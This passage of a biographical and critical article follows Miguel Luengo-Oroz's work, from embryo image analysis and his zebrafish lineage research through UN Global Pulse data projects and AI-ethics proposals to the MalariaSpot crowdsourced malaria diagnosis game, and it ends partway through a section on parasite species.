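# Miguel Luengo-Oroz: from biomedical image analysis to UN Global Pulse and Spotlab

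## Engineering training and the mapping of embryos, to 2011

Miguel Luengo-Oroz is a Spanish engineer who applies artificial intelligence (AI) to medical images and to humanitarian and development work. He studied in Madrid and Paris and wrote his doctoral thesis at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid (UPM) on the computer analysis of embryo images. In 2011 he joined UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation unit for data and AI, and later became its chief data scientist. He now runs Spotlab, a Madrid company that uses AI to read microscope images.

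Most dates for his posts come from profiles rather than employers' records. The table below draws on pages titled *Miguel Luengo-Oroz* on The Org, a site of company organisation charts, and BigSpeak, a speaker agency; a profile by Ashoka, a network of social entrepreneurs that made him a fellow; and what he told Hewitt in *Pathways to Impact*, an interview series from the nonprofit data.org.

| Years | Post | Source |
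|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Research scientist, UPM | The Org |
| 2011 | Data scientist, UN Global Pulse | Hewitt; The Org |
| From 2012 | Founder of MalariaSpot, an online game for malaria diagnosis | Ashoka |
| 2013–2016 | Research coordinator, United Nations | The Org |
| 2016–2022 | Chief data scientist, UN Global Pulse | BigSpeak |
| About 2022 | Senior adviser on frontier technologies, UN Global Pulse | Hewitt |
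| From 2018 | Founder and chief executive, Spotlab | The Org |

The chief data scientist entry is the least certain. Kostura (2016) introduced him as "chief data scientist" in the text of an August 2016 interview headlined *5 Q's for Miguel Luengo-Oroz, Chief Scientist at UN Global Pulse*. Undated biographies from the Skoll Foundation and UN Geneva also use "Chief Scientist", and both describe the job as leading the data science team across Global Pulse's offices, so the two titles probably refer to one post. He held it by August 2016, which fits BigSpeak's dates but doesn't confirm when he started. The end date is also doubtful. A data.org biography, *Miguel Luengo-Oroz, Ph.D*, puts the senior adviser post after the chief data scientist one, and he already had the adviser's title when he talked to Hewitt about the UN's work on the war in Ukraine, so BigSpeak's "2016–2022" may well cover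 both jobs.

### Madrid, Paris and red blood cells

Luengo-Oroz grew up in Asturias, in northern Spain. He told Hewitt that he started out in mathematics and signal processing, with engineering degrees in Spain and France. The Spanish degree is in telecommunications engineering, from UPM, and the French one, according to The Org, is the engineering diploma of the École des Mines in Paris. He also took a master's in cognitive science at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales (EHESS), also in Paris. His own promotional biography, *Miguel Luengo-Oroz*, lists both EHESS and the École Normale Supérieure for that degree, while a 2021 speaker page from the machine-learning conference AMLD lists only EHESS. A joint degree would explain the difference.

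Luengo-Oroz says that around the time of his master's he became interested in AI and creativity, and that in 2003 he built a program that wrote poetry. He does not explain how it worked.

His technical work from the same period is easier to pin down, and it was about blood. Luengo-Oroz, Angulo and colleagues (2005), in *Mathematical Morphology in Polar-Logarithmic Coordinates*, cite his 2004 master's thesis at the École des Mines, a study of red blood cells. The paper itself sets out a way of measuring their shape. Take a cell with its centre at (x₀, y₀) and replace each pixel's ordinary coordinates with two others, its angle around the centre and the logarithm of its distance from the centre:

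ρ = log √((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²)

In polar-logarithmic coordinates, a perfectly round cell outline becomes a straight line, and a dent or spike becomes a bump on that line. A bigger cell only shifts the line along the ρ axis, and a rotated cell only shifts it sideways. Because 360 degrees is the same direction as zero, the operations that follow have to wrap around at the edge. *Cyclic mathematical morphology in polar-logarithmic representation* (Luengo-Oroz and Angulo, 2009), a longer treatment, is called "cyclic" for this reason. The method works for round objects if the chosen centre is roughly right. Luengo-Oroz was measuring blood cells under a microscope eight years before MalariaSpot, and he worked on embryos in between.

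### The doctorate

Luengo-Oroz's 2009 thesis, *Mathematical Methods for Processing and Analyzing In-Vivo Fluorescence Images of Embryo Development*, is in UPM's repository. It belongs to the electronic engineering department of the telecommunications school, and Andrés Santos Lleó is the only supervisor on record.

The promotional biography describes the doctorate as a "Ph.D. (special prize)", and BigSpeak repeats the phrase. The repository entry does not mention a prize, but this is weak evidence against one because the entry is a catalogue record with no field for awards. The claim therefore rests on his own notes and on an agency that appears to have copied them.

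The thesis has four parts. The first is the zebrafish reconstruction that *Science* published a year later. In the second, he built a prototype atlas of gene activity by aligning the patterns of five genes on one template embryo. The third extends a family of image-processing operations from three dimensions to four by adding time. The last proposes a measure, "Morphogenetic Entropy", of how much information a cell carries in the family tree of an embryo's cells. It reflects how many kinds of descendant the cell can still produce and whether its divisions multiply one cell type or create new ones. He introduced it because biologists mostly described such trees in words.

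### From microscope images to a family tree of cells

Researchers film embryos in three dimensions to reconstruct the cell lineage, the record of which cell descends from which. Every minute or so, the microscope scans the embryo slice by slice, and the slices stack into a block of small cubes called voxels, each with a brightness value. A zebrafish embryo goes from 2 cells to 50,000 in 24 hours, and one recording takes up 10 to 100 gigabytes, too much for anyone to trace by hand. These figures come from *3D + t Morphological Processing* (Luengo-Oroz, Pastor-Escuredo and colleagues, 2012), which grew out of the third part of the thesis.

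Programs usually work in stages, starting by cleaning the image. Ordinary blurring removes speckle but also smears the borders between cells. *A workflow to process 3D+time microscopy images of developing organisms* (Faure, Savy and colleagues, 2016) uses an equation that smooths and sharpens at once. Luengo-Oroz did not co-write that paper, though several of his zebrafish co-authors did. His own filter slides a short line segment through the data, across time as well as space, and keeps only the bright structures into which the segment fits. It tries every orientation in turn. With 45-degree steps there are (3ⁿ − 1)/2 orientations in n dimensions: 4 in a flat image, 13 in a volume, and 40 once time counts as a dimension. A real membrane persists from frame to frame, so some segment running through time will fit inside it, while no segment will fit inside a speck of noise that appears only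 once.

The program then looks for nuclei, which appear as bright blobs in stained embryos. It treats brightness as a landscape of hills, flattens the small bumps and puts one marker on each remaining summit. Too little flattening gives one nucleus two markers, while too much merges two neighbouring nuclei.

The markers then serve as seeds for image segmentation, which divides the image into separate cells. A surface grows outward from each seed until it meets the membrane. Membrane staining is often patchy, but the method of Faure and colleagues can close a cell's outline across the gaps.

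The last step, tracking, links cells across frames to produce the lineage, a tree that forks where one cell links to two in the next frame. The program of Faure and colleagues first links each nucleus to the nearest one in the neighbouring frame, which causes errors where cells are crowded or move fast. It then improves the tree by simulated annealing, making random changes to the links and scoring each version with a cost function, a weighted sum of penalties for breaking known biological rules. Early on, it accepts some changes that worsen the score, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre tree, and later it accepts fewer such changes. A final pass deals with cells that have no mother or no descendants.

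### Scoring the result

To judge how good such a map is, researchers need to compare the program's answer with an expert's, which in this field they call the gold standard. The two most important measures are sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly clears.

Suppose an expert examines 1,000 bright spots and decides that 200 are nuclei and 800 are debris. The program accepts 180 of the 200 nuclei, so its sensitivity is 180/200, or 90%. It rejects 760 of the 800 debris spots, so its specificity is 760/800, or 95%. Even with these high rates, 40 of the 220 spots it accepts, or 18%, are debris. When non-cases far outnumber cases, a small error rate among the non-cases can produce many false detections relative to correct ones.

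Embryo researchers seldom report specificity, since almost every voxel in an image is a non-nucleus and the figure would always be near 100%. Faure and colleagues instead give sensitivity and the rate of false detections. Their experts checked more than 80,000 links and 1,200 cell divisions in one zebrafish recording. The program got 97.89% of links right from one frame to the next. If errors were independent, only about 64% of cells would be tracked through 21 frames without a break, though the true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster on the same difficult cells. The program detected only 67% of divisions, compared with 13% for the best of its rivals. The headline "lineage score" of 96% excludes divisions, so it does not reflect the third that the program missed.

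Luengo-Oroz and colleagues also tested their filter on an artificial embryo, for which the true membranes were known. They built 21 frames, in which 14 nuclei become 29, added noise and tried to recover the membranes. Their filter's results were a mean distance of 0.14 voxels from the true membranes, against 0.09 for an established method, and it ran about 30% faster. They call the two equally good, though the established method was slightly more accurate. Both errors are far smaller than a single voxel.

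### The zebrafish study

Olivier, Luengo-Oroz and colleagues (2010), in *Cell Lineage Reconstruction of Early Zebrafish Embryos Using Label-Free Nonlinear Microscopy*, reconstructed six unstained embryos from the single cell to the 1,000-cell stage, which takes ten rounds of division and about three hours. Under an infrared laser, some living structures emit light at exactly two or three times the beam's frequency. The double-frequency light comes from the mitotic spindle, the bundle of fibres that pulls the chromosomes apart when a cell divides. The triple-frequency light comes from boundaries between watery and fatty material, so it outlines the cells. Because the signal fades toward the middle of a round embryo, the laser moved in a spiral and spent longer on the innermost cells. It covered a half-sphere 440 micrometres in radius every 80 seconds, with voxels of 2 by 2 by 4 micrometres.

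Early zebrafish cells divide nearly in step and barely move between divisions, so the team could simplify the image analysis by reducing the whole film to ten volumes, one per round of division. The program searched each volume for the expected number of spindles (2, 4, 8 and so on), and a simple distance rule linked each cell to its two daughters. Spindle brightness rises and falls in a bell curve, and fitting that curve gave the time of each division to within a minute. To find the cell shapes, the program first assigned every point to its nearest cell centre and then moved the borders onto the visible membranes. Finding missed divisions, the weak spot of the 2016 workflow, was hardly a problem here, because the spindles mark divisions directly and their expected number was known.

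A person checked each round before the program went on to the next, since one wrong link corrupts everything below it in the tree. Olivier and colleagues call the reconstruction automated and the final trees error-free. Faure and colleagues later called it "semi-automated" and pointed out that it stops at ten divisions. Their description is fairer. The shortcut fails once cells start to move around and stop dividing in sync, which is also when tracking becomes hard.

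The team found that the cells' divisions drift out of step almost from the start, and steadily more so. This corrected the textbook picture, in which the cells divide in unison until they abruptly lose synchrony. "Asynchrony is the rule, and asymmetry is the rule," the embryologist Nadine Peyriéras, a senior author, told Akst in *See fish grow*. The average cycle shortened from 18.5 minutes to 15.5 by the fifth division, then lengthened to 18.5 by the tenth. After the 32-cell stage, deeper cells had longer cycles than those near the surface, enough to produce what looks like a wave of divisions crossing the embryo. Cell volume did not explain the differences in timing. The 32-cell embryo, which textbooks drew as a single layer, turned out to be partly double because its four central cells divide at right angles to the surface. The sample was only six embryos, but their timings agreed closely.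 The paper by Olivier and colleagues has 322 citations, according to the Institut Polytechnique de Paris's research portal.

Luengo-Oroz's main contribution to the paper was very probably the image analysis, with help from the Paris computing group that also signed the paper. The microscope and most of the embryology came from others. A note on the first page marks three of the twelve authors, Nicolas Olivier, Luengo-Oroz and Louise Duloquin, as equal contributors. Olivier belonged to an optics laboratory and Duloquin to a neurobiology institute. Luengo-Oroz and his supervisor Santos were the only two from UPM's biomedical imaging group. The first part of Luengo-Oroz's thesis describes the software for tracking divisions and segmenting membranes, applied to six embryos, and he had finished it before the paper went to *Science* in March 2010.

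He described the doctorate to Hewitt as "something like Google Earth of the first 1,000 cells of a vertebrate embryo". This describes the zebrafish work well, because a user can select any cell and see its position, shape, ancestors and the minute at which it divided. The figure of 1,000 is correct, as is his use of "we", since the work was collaborative. The comparison leaves out three of the thesis's four parts, including the gene atlas, which would have shown what the cells were doing as well as where they were.

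A paper in *Science* a year after his doctorate opened the way to an academic career, but according to Ashoka he turned it down because research moved too slowly for him. He attended a program at Singularity University, a school for technology entrepreneurs then based at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and joined a start-up that used mobile phones to collect data on water in Latin American slums. He was still working on embryos in February 2011, when he and his UPM colleagues submitted the paper on four-dimensional filtering. That year he also applied for a job at a new UN unit. He thought, as he later told Hewitt, that methods for tracking cells through an embryo might also help to work out where people go after an earthquake.

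## Data science and AI policy at UN Global Pulse, 2011 to 2022

Global Pulse was two years old when Luengo-Oroz joined it. In 2009, at the height of the financial crisis, world leaders asked UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon how it was affecting their countries, and he had little to tell them. Governments had only household surveys and censuses that were three to five years old, according to UN News' *The UN body with its finger on the pulse of sustainable development* (2015). Ban's office set up Global Pulse to look for faster signals in the records people create when they make a phone call, pay by card or post online.

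Global Pulse ran labs in New York, Jakarta and Kampala, and later one in Finland. Typically a UN agency brought a problem to the nearest lab, which then looked for a company or university with suitable data. Together they tested whether the new data matched something the agency already measured more slowly. In central Africa, for example, the lab compared tens of millions of anonymous phone records with 7,000 household surveys by the World Food Programme. Robert Kirkpatrick, the unit's director, told UN News that spending on mobile airtime was "an incredibly powerful predictor" of poverty, but he gave no figure to support this. Phone records were appealing because the agency ran those surveys only every two to four years, while a phone network records purchases continuously. But the records leave out people without phones, who are often the poorest.

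The Kampala lab tried to get around that problem with radio, which reaches far more Ugandans than the internet does. Its tool searched public broadcasts for the concerns people raised. Luengo-Oroz told Kostura that he sorted such sources by the human activity behind them: what people answer when asked, what they say in public, what they do with digital services, and what sensors pick up around them.

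### First data scientist, then head of a team

Luengo-Oroz said in *Pathways to Impact* that he was "the first data scientist working for any international organization". UN Geneva's speaker page, *Miguel Luengo-Oroz*, calls him "the first data scientist at the United Nations". This narrower claim is plausible, since he recalls that the UN had no job description for a data scientist and that his team wrote one, along with others for data engineers and visualisation specialists. The broader claim is supported only by his own statement, and it depends partly on the job title, because international organisations had employed statisticians for decades.

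The first vacancies drew few applicants, and they were not a diverse group. A decade later, he said, a UN data science post could attract hundreds. By then he had gone from being the only data scientist to leading a team. He was still chief data scientist in June 2021, according to the author note in *From Artificial Intelligence Bias to Inequality in the Time of COVID-19* (Technology and Society, 2021), so he probably became senior adviser on frontier technologies later that year or in 2022. That job included technologies the UN had barely begun to consider, such as neurotechnology. He wanted to know what consent would mean if a device could read and write directly to a person's neurons.

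### Reading national wealth from the post

In *The International Postal Network and Other Global Flows*, Hristova, Rutherford and colleagues (2016) asked whether the flow of letters and parcels between countries could stand in for missing development statistics. Luengo-Oroz was one of five authors, who came from Global Pulse, the University of Cambridge and the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The agency supplied nearly 14 million records of items sent since 2010, covering 201 countries and territories. Postal data was attractive because the post serves many places where few people use social media.

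The authors treated each country as a point in a network and each flow of mail as a link. They built five more networks in the same way, from trade, migration, flights, internet connections, and a combination of Twitter and Yahoo email traffic. To make the networks comparable, they divided each flow by the sending country's population and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A country's "weighted global degree" then combines all six:

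k(i) = [sum of w(i, j) over all partner countries j and all networks] / (n × m)

Here w(i, j) is the strength of the link from country i to country j in a given network, n is the number of countries and m is the number of networks (six). Only links that run in both directions count. A country scores high if it exchanges a lot, per head, with many partners and through several channels.

The team then compared countries' ranks on this score, and on simpler scores from each network, with their ranks on 14 indicators, including income, life expectancy, poverty and perceived corruption. The combined score was the best match for seven of them. It tracked GDP per head, life expectancy and the UN's Human Development Index especially well, and the postal score did almost as well. Literacy, schooling and mobile phone use were harder to match. In a second test, the team sorted each network into clusters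 of closely linked countries. Pairs of countries that shared a cluster in all six networks had the most similar indicators.

The results don't show that better connections make a country richer, as Hristova and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't show that the method could fill gaps in the statistics. To show that, the researchers would have needed to hide some countries' known figures and try to recover them, but they reported only correlations. The matches with 14 indicators are not independent successes, because rich countries tend to do well on most of them at once. The study's biggest omission is change over time. Global Pulse existed to detect sudden change, but the researchers averaged several years of flows and left early warning of economic shocks to future work. Their conclusion that physical networks beat digital ones is also shaky, since internet connections matched the indicators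 about as well as post did, and outward migration matched them poorly.

### A simulated refugee settlement

The COVID-19 project had more immediate users, the health officials in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. Cox's Bazar holds more than 900,000 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar and reported its first case in mid-May 2020. Officials had to choose among measures designed for places where people can stay at home. *Operational response simulation tool for epidemics within refugee and IDP settlements* (Aylett-Bullock, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a model built to compare their options. (IDPs are internally displaced people, who have fled without crossing a border.) Luengo-Oroz is the last of 15 authors, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Other authors came from the UN Refugee Agency, the World Health Organization and several universities.

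They began with a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the settlement's largest site. They used census counts to fill each block with virtual residents by age and sex. The program grouped these residents into households and placed them in shelters, which about three-quarters of real families share with another family. It then added places where people meet, such as aid distribution points, water pumps, religious centres and the "learning centres" that serve as schools.

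On each simulated day, every resident has up to four chances to go somewhere, with odds that depend on age and sex. People who are in the same place at the same time can infect each other. An infected person follows one of several courses, from no symptoms to death. The team adapted all this from June, a model of the epidemic in England. They started the simulation with 88 infections, in line with data from 24 May 2020.

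Masks show how a policy enters the model. If C is the share of people who wear masks correctly and E is the share of transmission that a mask blocks, the intensity of contact in a place changes from β to

β* = (1 − C × E) β

When half the people wear cotton masks that are 50% effective, contact intensity falls by a quarter. In the simulation, this halved cumulative infections, even though nobody wore masks in the shelters, where most transmission took place. Masks worn elsewhere kept people from bringing the virus home. The simulation counted infections only up to a fixed date, so some may have been delayed rather than prevented. In the formula, raising the share of people wearing masks (C) from 50% to 75% has the same effect as raising mask effectiveness (E) by that much. The authors thought it would probably be easier to get more people to wear homemade masks than to import better ones.

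Sending people with symptoms to isolation centres made almost no difference compared with caring for them at home, because by the time they fell ill they had usually infected the people they lived with. The researchers concluded that officials could keep the centres' beds for the sickest patients. Reopening the learning centres raised infections among children, and the increase soon spread to adults. Adding up to 100 learning centres to the existing 1,200 or so barely helped, but alternating children's attendance days helped more. Combining masks, distancing and better ventilation could cancel out nearly all of the added risk.

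Aylett-Bullock and colleagues could not check these results against the real epidemic because too few people in the settlement had been able to get tests. They took transmission rates from earlier research and compared policies instead of forecasting the epidemic. This was reasonable because models that give different infection counts can still rank the same measure first, but a wrong assumption can make the ranking wrong too. The isolation result, for instance, depends on people being most infectious before or around the time symptoms appear. The researchers moved that peak by 10% in each direction and found little change, which is reassuring, though the test was narrow. They also write that officials were starting to use the results in their decisions, but they don't name a decision that changed.

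### Water trucks and shelter counts

Luengo-Oroz's favourite lesson from this work is that the technology is often the easier part. His example in *Pathways to Impact* is a water-delivery project in a refugee camp in Jordan during the Syrian war. The first technical solution failed. The organisations providing the water, the truck drivers and the residents had different needs, and the team had to get them to agree before it tried again. The second solution, which was technically different, worked. He gives no dates or measurements, so the story illustrates his view more than it proves it. It is also unclear how much of the success came from the agreement and how much from the new design.

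He is more specific about counting shelters in satellite images. Aid agencies use the count to decide how many tonnes of food to send, so it has to be right, and an expert usually does it by hand. A program is useful to that expert if it gives a timely answer that they can check and correct within the agency's existing routine, which a good score on a standard benchmark doesn't guarantee. In his embryo research, by contrast, he scored a filter by its distance from the true cell membranes.

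### Phone records and the limits of anonymity

Global Pulse depended on companies sharing their data for public purposes, which it called data philanthropy. In 2015 UN News reported that the unit protected privacy by using only data sets with no personally identifiable information. *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (de Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is not enough. Earlier research on the phone records of 1.5 million people had found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Someone who knows roughly where a person was on four occasions can often find that person's entire record, even with the name and number removed.

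Luengo-Oroz was one of the paper's 21 authors, who also included staff of the phone companies Orange, Telenor and Vodafone. They also complained that fear about privacy blocked valuable work. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, qualified researchers, including some of the paper's authors, could not get phone data in time. The paper sets out four ways for an operator to share data when the user needs only totals, such as the number of people travelling between two cities.

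| Method | What the operator does | Main privacy threat | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | Alters a sample and hands over a copy under contract | Someone identifies people by matching the records with other location data | Early research by a few moderately trusted teams |
| Pre-computed indicators or synthetic data | Publishes statistics or artificial records | The figures expose an ethnic, religious or other minority group | Open release of established measures, such as travel flows |
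| Remote access | Lets researchers work on its own secure system and take away only totals | A researcher identifies one targeted person | Urgent work by highly trusted teams |
| Question and answer | Runs users' questions as code and returns checked answers | An attacker breaks into the server | Regular use by many outside organisations |

The last two methods are safer because the operator keeps the raw data and can cut off access if something goes wrong. They also cost more, since someone has to build and staff the system. The Flowminder Foundation used remote access to study where people went after the Nepal earthquake. De Montjoye and colleagues present the four methods as reasonable compromises and warn that none is a "silver bullet". They leave the risks to groups largely to legal review and ethics committees.

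Luengo-Oroz's team at Global Pulse also worked on ways to assess a project's possible harms in advance. In *Pathways to Impact*, he states the principle behind them, which is that a project should not go ahead if its risks are too great and nobody can reduce them. He does not mention a project that the team stopped for this reason.

Governments also sought his advice. The Org's profile, *Miguel Luengo-Oroz*, lists him as an expert adviser on AI and big data to Spain's industry ministry from 2017. It also lists the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum of governments and experts. The Spanish role is better supported, because his 2021 author note in Technology and Society also mentions the Spanish government's expert group on AI strategy. Neither biography describes what he recommended, so his published articles are a better guide to his views.

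### The case for solidarity

In 2019, Luengo-Oroz set out his main proposal in *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI*, a one-page letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence*. He cites a count in which only six of 84 sets of AI guidelines mentioned solidarity. He found this odd because the idea appears in more than 30% of the world's constitutions. By solidarity he means that people should share the prosperity and burdens that AI creates, and that developers should assess AI's long-term effects before they build or release a system.

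His most concrete idea is a royalty. Doctors who teach a program to recognise a disease would be paid each time it makes a diagnosis, and writers whose text trained a program would be paid whenever it produced an article. The proposal would presumably have cost his own image-reading company, Spotlab, money. He doesn't explain how to divide the payment, though, and a program may learn from many thousands of images, with no obvious way to tell how much each one contributed to a given diagnosis. He also suggests a tax on automation, which avoids this problem because the state doesn't have to trace contributions, but it gives up the link between a person's work and their reward.

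Other proposals concern countries. He wanted publicly available AI models for purposes such as farming and pandemic response. He also wanted a procedure for declaring a global "AI emergency", like the one for health emergencies, so that other governments would come to the affected country's aid. His example was a flood of fake videos of ethnic violence on election day in a country with a history of genocide. He wanted an AI model's expected benefits to outweigh its carbon footprint. He also wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and possibly a halt to technologies such as facial recognition until their effects were clear.

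One objection is that guidelines calling for fairness may already require much the same sharing of benefits, so counting the word "solidarity" could exaggerate the gap. Luengo-Oroz points out that the word has other meanings. The Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement of AI principles, uses it for the bonds between people, which a royalty might not affect. His principle adds most in the emergency plan, because fairness alone doesn't clearly oblige one country to help another with a crisis it did not cause. The letter is too short to settle who would declare such an emergency or pay for the response.

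In Ashoka's *AI, Solidarity and the Future of Humanity*, he described the same idea as a move to "humanity centric AI". He wanted developers to consider humanity as a whole, including future generations.

### Bias during the pandemic

In the Technology and Society article, he and four colleagues applied the concern about inequality to medical AI. They argue that bias can enter when developers choose the problem, collect and label data, design and tune the program, or interpret its results. A program can also work well where its developers tested it and fail elsewhere. For example, one trained to tell healthy lungs from lungs with COVID-19 may label tuberculosis as COVID-19 in a country where tuberculosis is common. Poor regions with few scanners contribute little to the training data and may be unable to use the finished product.

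Missing data can make such failures hard to detect. Of 1,518 COVID-19 studies in a public trial registry, only six had collected data on ethnicity. Efforts to combat false information also had gaps, because they concentrated on social media and widely spoken languages. In many poorer countries people get their news from radio, which the Kampala lab had chosen to analyse.

The authors advise developers to look beyond average accuracy and ask for whom a program works worst. Teams can follow this good advice only if they collect data that would show the difference. The article is better at identifying ways AI could widen inequality than at showing that it did so during the pandemic. Its clearest example of harm, a healthcare algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients by using past costs to estimate medical needs, predates COVID-19.

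Two of the authors, Joseph Bullock and Katherine Hoffmann Pham, also worked on the Cox's Bazar model, which avoided some of these mistakes. It used local population data and accounted for refugees' need to leave their shelters for water and aid. Its estimates of how often people fell seriously ill still started from British data, which the team adjusted using rates of other diseases in Myanmar.

### From prototypes to regular use

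Luengo-Oroz acknowledged in *Pathways to Impact* that some projects had failed, change had sometimes been slower than he expected, and the UN still had work to do to scale up its innovations. In an article published by the United Nations (2018), Global Pulse had complained more directly of "too few examples of compelling operational projects" that showed how to use big data at scale. It partly blamed privacy barriers and companies' lack of incentives to share data.

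The most useful outside assessment covers only the Jakarta lab. Henderson and Rakhmani (2021), in *Independent Strategic Review*, examined it for the Australian government, which had allocated 16.78 million Australian dollars to the lab for 2014 to 2023. They also reviewed two other Australian-funded programmes, and interviewed more than 80 people across the three programmes. They found that the lab had informed policy, particularly in its later years, by offering practical solutions to problems its partners cared about. For example, its work with Indonesia's state railway and the ride-hailing company Gojek led to new measures to protect women travelling at night.

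Henderson and Rakhmani were less positive about wider adoption. The lab trained people mainly on the job and in small numbers, and spreading its methods through the Indonesian government would take far more than it could provide. They thought the lab would probably survive a gradual loss of Australian money, but almost certainly at a much smaller size. They did not assess Luengo-Oroz or the New York team in their review, but they described the same difficulty that he and Global Pulse had acknowledged.

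By the end of 2022, UN Global Pulse had broadened from a data and AI initiative into the Secretary-General's Innovation Lab, according to its *Annual Report 2022* (2023). Its report for 2025, *Scaling What Matters* (2026), lists AI mapping of refugee shelters among the projects the unit was expanding.

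## MalariaSpot and diagnosis by online players, 2012 to 2019

Luengo-Oroz kept working on medical images after he joined Global Pulse. On 25 April 2012, World Malaria Day, he and two colleagues released MalariaSpot, an online game in which players look for malaria parasites in photographs of blood. The game came out of UPM's biomedical imaging group, where he had done his doctorate. It was a first test of crowdsourced diagnosis, which combines many untrained people's readings of an image into one result.

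### Reading a blood smear

Laboratories look for malaria in a blood smear, a drop of blood spread on glass and stained. They normally prepare both a thick smear and a thin one. The thick smear is many cells deep, so each view through the microscope takes in more blood, and parasites are easier to find when there are few of them. By one estimate, it is 10 to 20 times as sensitive as the thin smear. The thin smear is a single layer of intact cells, so a microscopist can identify the species from the shape of the parasite and of the cell around it.

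The World Health Organization (WHO) sets out the procedure in *Microscopy Examination of Thick and Thin Blood Films* (2016). A microscopist must search at least 100 fields (the area visible through the lens at one time) of the thick smear before reporting that there are no parasites. If parasites turn up, the microscopist reads another 100 fields to check for a second species, then confirms the species on the thin smear.

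Doctors also want a parasite count, because it indicates how severe the infection is. Microscopists count parasites and white blood cells together, usually until they reach 200 white cells, or 500 if parasites are scarce. Blood contains roughly 8,000 white cells per microlitre, so 50 parasites counted alongside 500 white cells gives 50/500 × 8,000 = 800 parasites per microlitre.

*Crowdsourcing Malaria Parasite Quantification* (Luengo-Oroz, Arranz and Frean, 2012) states both that a count can take an expert more than 20 minutes and that confirming a negative result can take up to 20. The second figure fits WHO's procedure better. Confirming a negative means examining 100 fields, which takes 20 minutes at 12 seconds each, whereas a count against 500 white cells covers only 25 to 33 fields of a well-made smear.

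### The game

Luengo-Oroz designed the game and analysed the data, Asier Arranz wrote the software, and John Frean of South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases supplied the images. The 28 images all came from thick smears containing *Plasmodium falciparum*, the species that causes most malaria deaths. The team picked smears with medium to low numbers of parasites, which suited a one-minute game and are the ones on which counting programs and experts disagree most. Experts had already marked the parasites in each image, and the game scored players against those marks.

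Players had a minute to click on every parasite in an image. An icon showed at once whether each click was right. A wrong click, for instance on a white blood cell, brought a time penalty that grew with each level. Players who found all the parasites moved on to another image. If they missed any, the game ended.

The figures usually quoted for the first month match those in the paper: 12,105 games, 270,207 clicks and players from 95 countries. The number of players is less certain, because "more than 6000" is a count of internet addresses, and a whole university may share one. About 79% of clicks landed on a parasite, and roughly a third of players cleared an image.

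### From clicks to a count

Players who click on the same parasite rarely hit the same pixel, so the program first had to group the clicks. It assigned clicks on a known parasite to that parasite. It merged other clicks that lay closer together than the width of a typical parasite, and treated each cluster as a "phantom parasite". For example, all the clicks inside one white blood cell counted as votes for one phantom parasite.

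The program then applied a quorum, accepting an object as a parasite if at least X out of Y games had marked it. In the invented example below, seven people have played an image that contains four parasites, and at least one of them has also clicked on a white cell and three specks of stain.

| Object | Votes out of 7 | Quorum of 2 | Quorum of 3 | Quorum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite A | 7 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
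| Parasite B | 6 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Parasite C | 5 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Parasite D | 3 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| White blood cell | 2 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Three specks of stain | 1 each | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Score | | 100% − 25% = 75% | 100% − 0% = 100% | 75% − 0% = 75% |

The last row shows the paper's "discrimination index", the share of true parasites accepted minus the share of phantoms accepted. Raising the quorum rejects more mistakes but also misses more of the parasites that are harder to spot. For each group size up to 30, the team drew 1,000 random sets of games per image and looked for the quorum with the best average score. The best quorum was 3 for 7 games, with a score of 90%, and 4 for 10 games, with a score of 95%.

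A score of 99% took 22 games from players of any experience, or 13 from players who had cleared at least one image. For those who had cleared four images, 4 games were enough. The authors fitted an equation to these results:

D = 1 − e^−(0.69 + 0.24g + 0.13gt)

D is the score, g the number of games combined and t the number of levels the players had completed, which the authors treat as minutes of training. The last term makes training count for more in a bigger group. If ten players have each completed one level, it adds 1.3 to the sum in brackets, about as much as five extra games from beginners.

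For beginners, the equation gives 91% for 7 games and 95% for 10, close to the measured scores. It underestimates the number of games needed for higher scores, predicting 99% from 17 beginners' games when reaching that score took 22. The curve is almost flat there, so a tiny error in the score amounts to several games. The equation's suggested use, deciding how many players a real system needs, has to allow for this error.

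### How much the 99% means

The figure of 13 games comes from players who had managed to clear an image. The paper calls them "players trained for 1 minute", but nobody assigned them to training. They may have improved with practice or been better at the game from the start, and the study can't separate the two. The analysis also appears to have kept their whole games, including the cleared images, in which they had by definition found every parasite.

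Instant feedback probably raised all the scores, because a player who clicks on a white cell and sees that this is wrong will leave the other white cells alone. The game could give this feedback only because experts had already read every image. With a new patient's smear, players would get no corrections and no signal that they had finished.

The claim that the crowd matched an expert is also weaker than it sounds. Experts supplied the reference reading, so they score 100% by definition, and the study has no second expert to compare with the players. The project's entry in the EU-Citizen.Science directory, *Malaria Spot*, uses the stronger phrase "a perfect parasite count", where the paper has "almost perfect".

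Still, the players' votes helped correct the reference reading. In one image, a spot that the reference didn't count as a parasite drew as many votes as the real parasites. The team looked again and found that it was a parasite left out by mistake. On average, it took about seven beginners' games to match Frean's counting program. The program's results varied a lot from image to image, whereas the players' were fairly steady.

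A separate group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had much the same idea at the same time. *Distributed Medical Image Analysis and Diagnosis through Crowd-Sourced Games* (Mavandadi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2012) describes its project, BioGames. Players looked at images of single red blood cells from thin smears and "killed" infected ones with a syringe. They had to score over 99% on a practice round before they could start. The game included some cells whose status was already known to measure each player's reliability, which the program took into account when it combined the answers. In the largest test, 20 players judged 7,045 cells, and their combined answers agreed with an expert's on 98.8% of them. *A Review on the Applications of Crowdsourcing in Human Pathology* (2017) reports that the group later reached the same conclusion with over 2,000 players. Both projects support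 the narrow claim that beginners can quickly learn to recognise a malaria parasite.

### Telling species apart

MalariaSpot players looked for only one species of malaria parasite, but treatment depends on which of five species a patient has. *P. vivax* and *P. ovale*, for instance, can lie dormant and cause relapses, so patients infected with either need an additional drug.

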